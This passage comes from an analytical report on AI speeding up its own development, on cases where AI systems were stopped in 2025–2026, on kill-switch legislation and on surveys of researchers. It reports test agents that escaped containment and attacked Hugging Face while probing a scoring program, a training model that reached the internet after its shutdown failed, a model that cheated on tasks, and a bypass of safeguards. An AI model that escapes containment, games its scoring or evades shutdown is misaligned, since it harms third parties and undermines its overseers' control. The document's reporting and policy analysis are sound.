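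Even when the acceleration had already happened, it was hard to tell whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The company's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, according to Zinner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. This supports Yudkowsky's doubts about alarms, because people who had agreed on the threshold in advance still could not agree on whether the company had crossed it.

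Meeting the threshold does not stop any research. Zinner lists what Anthropic plans to do at that point:

- record its critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats from staff or from AI systems
- carry out ambitious security research
- examine its models systematically for harmful aims
- improve its tests of the safeguards on its models
- publish risk reports, which outsiders would review

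The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI companies to slow down together. The threshold is thus closer to a trigger for more monitoring than to a rule for stopping. Vinge expected competition to keep even people who saw the danger from stopping.

### When faster research leads to an explosion

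Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement to speed up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one, so doubling the pace of research once does not produce it. Progress continues at a steady exponential rate if the two effects are equal, and slows if difficulty rises faster.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the pace of progress depends on computing power. Suppose the latest doubling of AI's ability took 12 months, the next requires twice as much work, and the better AI supplies four times as much research labour. If only labour matters, research goes four times as fast and the next doubling takes six months. But if experiments matter equally and the company gets no more computing power for them, as in Cotra's model, research goes only twice as fast and the next doubling takes 12 months again.

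| Labour after one doubling of ability | Length of the next doubling if labour is all that matters | Length if computing power for experiments stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 12 months | 17 months |
| Four times as much | 6 months | 12 months |
| Eight times as much | 3 months | 8.5 months |

In the middle row, the shortage of computing power turns an explosion into steady growth. In the last row, research still accelerates, but less sharply. Assuming fixed computing power is also harsh, because companies keep buying more chips. But assuming equal importance may be too generous. If some experiments have to run for months, even abundant, skilled labour cannot finish them in a week.

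METR's finding compares only two periods, so it can't show which row is closest to the truth. The pace could have doubled and then levelled off, as it seems to have done after the reasoning models appeared in 2024. Cotra's partial answer is that easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution would have to keep rising just to sustain the doubled rate. If the rate holds for another year without a jump in computing power, that alone would suggest that AI is becoming steadily more useful to research, but not that the gains outrun the growing difficulty.

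### The sceptical readings

Narayanan made a different objection in a September 2026 note, arguing that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating the process. A manager who hands most tasks to an assistant still decides what the office is for and when to change plans. Anthropic's figures fit this distinction, since Claude leads about a quarter of the work but does none of it without people.

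Narayanan therefore thinks rules should instead target fully closed-loop self-improvement, in which no person takes part. Reaching that point would also signal to governments that his exception for self-improving AI had begun to apply. But waiting until then may mean acting too late. METR objected in May that Anthropic's argument about its own risks overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A company could also comply with the rule without slowing down by keeping one employee to approve whatever the AI proposed. A ban on closed-loop self-improvement may be sensible, but governments would need to start monitoring well before AI reached that point.

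The technologist Ramez Naam raised another doubt in a September 2026 essay titled *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* The public evidence makes this a fair question. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and TasteVal found no acceleration in the quality of final solutions. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures and found none on one of them, an index built from unusual machine-learning tasks. Naam wrote his essay two months before METR published its results from unreleased models. Those results are evidence of acceleration at one company, but they don't show an intelligence explosion.

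In November the economist Noah Smith asked whether an intelligence explosion would matter at all. It might matter less than people expect, because of the outside limits on AI, such as clinical trials, that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But those limits would slow the economy much more than they would slow an AI that breaks into computers or copies itself.

To tell these readings apart, researchers would need to repeat the measurement in a year, include unreleased models, and account for growth in computing power. If AI gave research a one-time speedup, Anthropic should make about two years of progress at the old pace in the next 12 months, or less as ideas become harder to find. If the gains compound and the pace doubles again, it should make about four. METR's methods gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9 this time, so a result of 2.5 would not settle the question, but a result of 4 would be hard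 to explain as a one-time speedup. A rise in fully autonomous work from zero would answer Narayanan's objection more directly.

Only people with access to the companies' internal data could make these measurements in time. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might let legislators see the evidence left out of the public report.

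## Attempts to stop AI systems already running, 2025 and 2026

Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is of little use unless somebody can act on it. Between August 2025 and September 2026, AI companies, the US government and the victim of an AI attack stopped systems that were already running. These cases are more direct evidence of whether people can stop AI than the phase-outs of leaded petrol and CFCs, although a single company controlled the AI in each case.

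| What stopped | Who stopped it | Authority | How fast | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | Its own product decision | At once | No, it returned within days |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic, on a US government order | Export controls | Under five hours from the order | Yes, until the government lifted the order 18 days later |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, the victim | Control of its own systems | Before anyone had identified the attacker | Yes, on Hugging Face's systems |
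| An OpenAI training run, September 2026 | OpenAI | Its own safety rules | About 2 hours 45 minutes | Yes, and a wider pause lasted until October 1 |

### The return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's standard model, from the models users could choose. GPT-4o had been available for about fifteen months, and many people had grown fond of its warm manner. After they protested, Altman promised on August 8 to bring it back for paying subscribers, and they regained access within days.

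OpenAI needed no one's permission to withdraw the model and had no technical difficulty doing so, but it gave way because its customers objected. Although they already had a substitute that was more capable by most measures, they wanted the old model's personality.

In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, and this time did not reverse the decision. It gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That was probably several hundred thousand people, and some of them campaigned to keep it. Attachment to a model can evidently fade once most users have moved to another, at least when the company replaces it with a newer chatbot.

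### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests about computer security. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Two days later Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told the government that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards.

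Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company said that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down, without explaining the threat. The deadline passed with Fable still available.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the government's written order at 5:21 p.m. The order used export controls, which limit what American companies may supply to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. That evening, Willison (2026) used a script to send Fable a greeting about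 once a minute. The model replied at 9:58 p.m. but was no longer available a minute later.

Anthropic cut off a model that it said hundreds of millions of people could use, less than five hours after the order and about a day after Amazon's warning. By comparison, governments took 13 years to agree on limits for CFCs. Anthropic acted only once it had a legal order, not in response to the request alone.

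When Amodei realised that the order meant taking the models offline, the commerce secretary told him that was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, writes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the government has neither published the order nor stated its legal basis.

The evidence behind the order was also disputed. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's tests. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the ability that had alarmed officials was still available in other models after the order removed Fable. An official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because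 they fell short of Mythos. Anthropic seems to have been assessing what Amazon's method had unlocked, while the government worried about what else the model could do if its safeguards failed.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and National Security Agency found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

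This strongly suggests that a government can stop a commercial AI model quickly, even on thin evidence. It is weaker evidence about breaking a dependence on AI, because the public had been using Fable for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. The error message Willison received included an instruction to use one of them.

As Anthropic described the order, the company could also still train a successor and let its American employees use the model. The order restricted the model's spread, but any contribution the model made to the company's AI research could have continued.

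The order affected other developers too. That summer OpenAI protested but delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although their agreement was only voluntary. One person familiar with the June order called it "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not defy the White House.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

A month later, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some got out of the test environment onto the open internet. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

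Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked. That finding is not evidence of a plan to escape human control, but the agents still broke into another company's systems.

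Hugging Face needed no legal order to defend itself, but it could only remove the agents from its own systems because it did not control the computers they ran on. If the agents had moved on to another company, that company would have had to detect and stop them too. Ending such an attack at its source requires knowing whose agents they are.

The test used a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This shows that a model can be dangerous before its release. A government that inspected models only just before release would have had no reason to inspect this one yet.

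The incident also supports part of the case for waiting. Kapoor and Narayanan want society to build defences that work wherever an attack comes from, and Hugging Face's defences worked. But the company had the staff and tools to notice the intrusion, which a small hospital might lack.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some AI training for two weeks and announced new rules for monitoring. Monitors would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they had to pause the training run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

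The next serious incident came on September 20, when an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet, which the company had meant to prevent. The monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes, half the permitted time, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the shutdown failed.

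OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It ended on October 1.

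In October OpenAI said it would no longer give its most advanced models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In November it described a central halt system in *Managing frontier AI risk* that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, compared with the two and a half hours in September.

Those 35 seconds cover only the last step. If monitors took 15 minutes to raise an alarm and staff took 30 minutes to decide, the switch would account for about 1% of the total time. Further improvement would have to come mostly from noticing problems sooner and deciding faster. The September incident also showed that a company can believe its shutdown works until it has to use it, so regular drills matter at least as much as the rated speed.

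Being able to stop an AI system also takes a lot of computing power, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A competitor without such monitoring could use that computing power to train better models.

Outsiders may not hear about a voluntary pause. In August, Anthropic revealed two steps it had not disclosed at the time. In February it had undone some training of an earlier Mythos model after finding that the model had learned to cheat on its tasks, and in April it had frozen some of its training environments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported a pause at Anthropic in early September.

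A company can also interpret its own rules in its favor. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to stop developing any model that reaches Critical, the most dangerous level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached that level in computer security. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments. But development continued, as Perez notes. OpenAI could argue that uncertainty about the Critical level is not the same as reaching it, and isolation was a real precaution.

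OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days. Like the seven-month pause in recombinant DNA research, it gave people time to repair their safeguards before continuing as planned. Nobody has yet tried to pause for a year while competitors catch up.

### What usually stops harmful AI

Famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones, so Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He used 80 of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 to develop a set of questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately answered those questions about the remaining 1,400. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had set in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

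In 972 cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Companies withdrew it in 76 cases. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist messages. Government agencies stopped the system in 58 cases, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in 32.

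The 80% figure makes AI look harder to stop than it is, because Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. In 2016 a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counted the incident as one without a stop.

In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. Perez describes the same failure with a much simpler machine, an escalator at a station near Boston. In February 2026 a man fell on it and was caught in the steps. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later.

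In the other 632 cases, stopping the system was possible in principle, but nobody had the means or the authority to do it. Perez asked which of the two was missing.

| Type of harm | Cases | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, such as fraud | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal, such as biased risk scores | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 286 | 83% | 17% |
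| Physical | 64 | 20% | 80% |

Overall, legal authority was missing in 80% of these cases. The pattern reversed for agentic systems, where the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases. But Perez counts driverless cars and robots as agentic systems. Of those 30 cases, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the result is weak evidence about agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

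Perez found resistance to being stopped in only two of the 1,213 incidents. A driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political subject despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither looks much like a system trying to preserve itself. The collection also ends before the incidents of summer 2026, and a record of older, weaker systems cannot show how more capable ones will behave.

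Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for other systems. Perez does not know whether this is because institutions distrust autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. He also warns that his classification of systems by autonomy is one of his least reliable.

Perez acknowledges other weaknesses. The database contains only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a system that someone stopped before it did harm, so the true rate of stopping could be higher. The two language models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. When Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed five.

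The finding about missing legal authority depends especially on his rule of classing deepfakes and similar material spread through platforms as a legal gap, because the victims mainly lacked a legal remedy. Platforms also have no reliable technical way to screen out such material in advance, so another researcher could reasonably class many of these cases as technical gaps.

The figures also do not give a value for *q*, the chance that late action succeeds, because in many of the incidents where the system was not stopped, nobody tried to stop it.

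### Who may order a stop

Perez also examined 40 laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to make stopping possible. They are the European Union's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

Only three of the seven deal with halting a system while it runs. The EU requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no public authority the power to press it. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to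 prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts that a power spread so widely across government would work in an emergency. He thinks Vietnam's law divides responsibility most completely. Developers there must respond to a serious incident, by suspending the system if necessary, and government agencies can also order a suspension.

No American law written for AI gives an official the power to halt a running system. A California labelling rule comes closest. It requires a developer to revoke a business customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer changes an AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made.

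This gap is why the government turned to export controls in June. The United States had no suitable law and still got Fable withdrawn the same evening, so counting laws is an incomplete measure of a government's power to stop a system. Anthropic complied while objecting publicly. A clear law would help most against a company that refused, since that company could go to court and might keep its model running while judges considered whether export controls covered the case.

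A single order may also not be enough to stop an AI agent, because the program that directs the agent and the model it uses often run on different companies' servers. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model itself, its connections to other tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. If the model stops, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received, and it may start again elsewhere if its server is shut down. None of the 40 instruments provides for halting an agent in several places at once, and no halt can take back a payment or message the agent has already sent.

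### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill would cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

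These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a company to take any of these measures. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days, though richer companies could afford to resist for longer.

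*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to both the June order and the July break-in. As written, the bill might not have applied to either. The department could act only after a "covered incident", such as unintended behaviour by an AI that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage, sabotage of a shutdown, or a loss of control. Fable had done nothing of the kind by June 12. Researchers had shown that they could get past its safeguards, but this would not itself have counted as a covered incident, even if it gave reason to fear one.

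The July case is harder to judge. The bill excludes incidents inside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in a test. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill applies to companies through the systems they sell, and this model was unreleased. The September training run would raise the same difficulty, because the bill does not clearly cover a dangerous model that is still internal.

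The bill is better designed for what happens after an order. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to check that confirmation. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether to require a switch to a backup or an earlier version.

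In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, and House Democrats had just elected him to their leadership, starting in January. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A power to block releases would fit the Fable case better than the House bill does, but it would still come too late for danger that arises in testing.

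### Published models, rival makers and essential services

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because people used it through services that the company or its partners ran, and nobody else had a copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) gives up that control because anyone can keep running a downloaded copy.

The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, estimates that models with published weights are 3 to 12 months behind the best. It describes the risks as spreading irreversibly once the weights are published. On that estimate, withdrawing the best hosted model might keep its abilities out of general circulation for less than a year, unless governments also prevented other developers from publishing an equivalent. Those months could still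 give people time to repair software or strengthen other defences.

Each successful stop also involved only one organisation. The June order covered one American company, and OpenAI paused in September while its competitors were free to continue. Nobody has tried to stop every leading developer at once, which would need several governments to cooperate, so the speed of the Fable withdrawal is no guide to how long that would take.

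The third untested case is AI that people cannot safely do without. Operators shut down a chemical plant in a fixed sequence because an abrupt stop can cause the leak they want to prevent. A hospital or power grid that relied on AI might need similar care, but none of the instruments Perez examined specifies the order of steps for a stop.

The usual answer is to keep an older model ready, as Anthropic did when it sent Fable's users to Opus 4.8. That works when the danger is specific to the newest model. If a whole family of models shared a fault, the backup would have it too, and the hospital would need either another developer's AI or staff who could still do the work.

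## What surveys and public statements show about researchers' sense of urgency

To stop every leading AI developer at once, several governments would have to agree that it was necessary, and they would probably ask AI researchers for advice. The main surveys of researchers ask how far off very capable AI is, how fast it should arrive and whether people could switch it off, and researchers disagree about all three. The surveys don't ask when people will lose the ability to stop AI.

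### Support for safety research and for slowing down

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal answered its questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, first released in 2024) reported that 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

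Far fewer wanted AI to slow down. Asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% of respondents chose a slower pace (including 5% who chose "much slower"), 27% the current one and 39% a faster one.

Many respondents also separated the importance of a danger from its urgency. The survey described the worry that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want, and just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. This view is close to the case for waiting, though the people who held it took the danger seriously.

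### How wording changes the answers

Newspapers mostly reported the survey's figures on extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the question. The figure was 47% for extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI, and 51% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second event is a case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and the gap is small enough to be chance, so differences of a few percentage points in these figures mean little.

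Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The form of the question also mattered. People asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

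*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey, analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Asked to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

The two surveys can both be right, because a researcher may think that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already spreading. The 3% also depends on how the research team sorted the answers. They put worries about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%) in separate categories. Adding these would bring the total to at most about 10%, roughly level with malicious use.

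O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and treats researchers as forecasters, which hides how unsure they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggested that the survey was biased towards alarm. Asking people about extinction probably does make them take it more seriously. But a question that lets researchers choose only one worry can't show how many of them think extinction is a real possibility, because it hides their other worries.

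### AI as a tool or as an agent

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published papers at a major conference, and 111 took part in his survey. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

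| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

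The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that humans could turn it off, and that others overstated the danger. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted more caution.

Many participants did not fit neatly into either cluster. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 42% thought AGI was too distant to worry about, at least 19% agreed with both. They may have thought that specialists should study the danger but that other people did not need to worry about it yet.

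In this sample, academics and industry staff gave similar answers, but safety researchers' answers differed. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of this group came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, so its members are too few and too alike to represent the field.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. It is hard to tell whether familiarity or worry came first, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

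In an experiment within the survey, each participant read one of four passages at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. The warnings produced no clear change in opinion. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics are unconvinced only because they haven't heard the arguments, since reading one short passage is not the same as knowing a subject, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

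### Views inside the leading companies

Staff at companies building the most capable AI may hold different views from others in industry. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven then working at such companies and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

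The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as AI's inability to tell a groundbreaking idea from a mediocre one. All the company researchers said that colleagues regularly discussed these scenarios and that their employers encouraged these discussions. One doctoral student said that academics who raised the subject risked being mocked as crackpots.

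This divide has two plausible explanations. People at the companies have watched AI overcome one supposed obstacle after another, sometimes before the public could. But the companies also attract people who already believe in AI, and they have investors to impress. Both explanations may be true, and 25 interviews aren't enough to separate them.

Recent forecasts give some support to the company researchers. In Forecasting Research's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a test of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. This is only one test, and its problems change.

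Many interview participants also expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use. Field and colleagues' summary gives the figure as 17 of 25, while their results give it as half of the 20 participants who answered clearly. On either figure, a large share of these researchers expected that a government waiting for public release would miss the models that matter most.

Participants disagreed about red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One warned that a red line could hold back useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. Another said that the more precisely people define a limit, the less closely it matches the danger they have in mind. Almost all favoured more transparency, including some who opposed red lines.

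### Who answers these surveys

Most people invited to these surveys did not answer. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, gives the AI Impacts response rate as 15%. At that rate, if 70% of those who answered wanted more safety research, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 11% to 96%, depending on the views of those who didn't. The extremes are very unlikely, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But they could compare only known characteristics, such as seniority, not the opinions of people who never replied.

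The London survey was larger but had a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed responses from 4.3% of those invited. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and a survey like this can miss the small group who work on the most advanced models.

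The interviewers invited 182 people, whom they found partly by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and partly through recommendations and contacts in an AI safety training programme. People who have written about self-improving AI are more likely to think it matters, so the result of 20 out of 25 doesn't show how common the view is among researchers in general.

All four studies also collected their answers before Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026 and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Those events may have changed many minds, but nobody appears to have repeated a large survey since.

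### What people have been willing to sign

Public statements are more recent, but they show only what people are willing to say under their own names. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as reported in Axios' *First look*. Later that month employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

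| Call | What it asks for | When people must act |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Before superintelligence, with no date |
| AI Futures Project | A slowdown that the United States and China can verify, with AI companies open about everything except their models' weights | Early enough to delay superintelligence until 2040 |
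| *Pacing the Frontier* | US support for an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI development | Prepare now, with no date for slowing down |
| Amodei | Slower improvement of AI models, checked by outside evaluators working inside the companies | Now |

The employees' letter had 1,324 signatures by August 2, according to Willison (2026). Signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control.

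The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to pause later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he signed because he thought it would be negligent not to plan for one. The letter is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies support preparing for a halt, but weak evidence that they want one.

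It is also unclear how many of their colleagues agree. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a count from the first evening that compared signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The employee totals include people who do no research, and many employees may not have seen the letter by then. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

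John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. His reason recalls Yudkowsky's argument about fire alarms, because each researcher could now see that rivals shared the worry. Kokotajlo became more optimistic about the future after the letter appeared, though he stressed that his probabilities were guesses.

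Amodei went further than the letter he had signed. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

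His proposal has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but did not propose halting training. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

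Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He said models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. This is close to LeCun's argument that safety work has to wait for a design, except that Amodei thinks researchers no longer need to wait. If he is right, waiting was reasonable until recently, and anyone who gave the same advice in 2023 and 2026 was wrong in at least one of those years.

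Leaders of some other large AI companies supported his call, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Altman had already told reporters in July that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Self-interest and distraction

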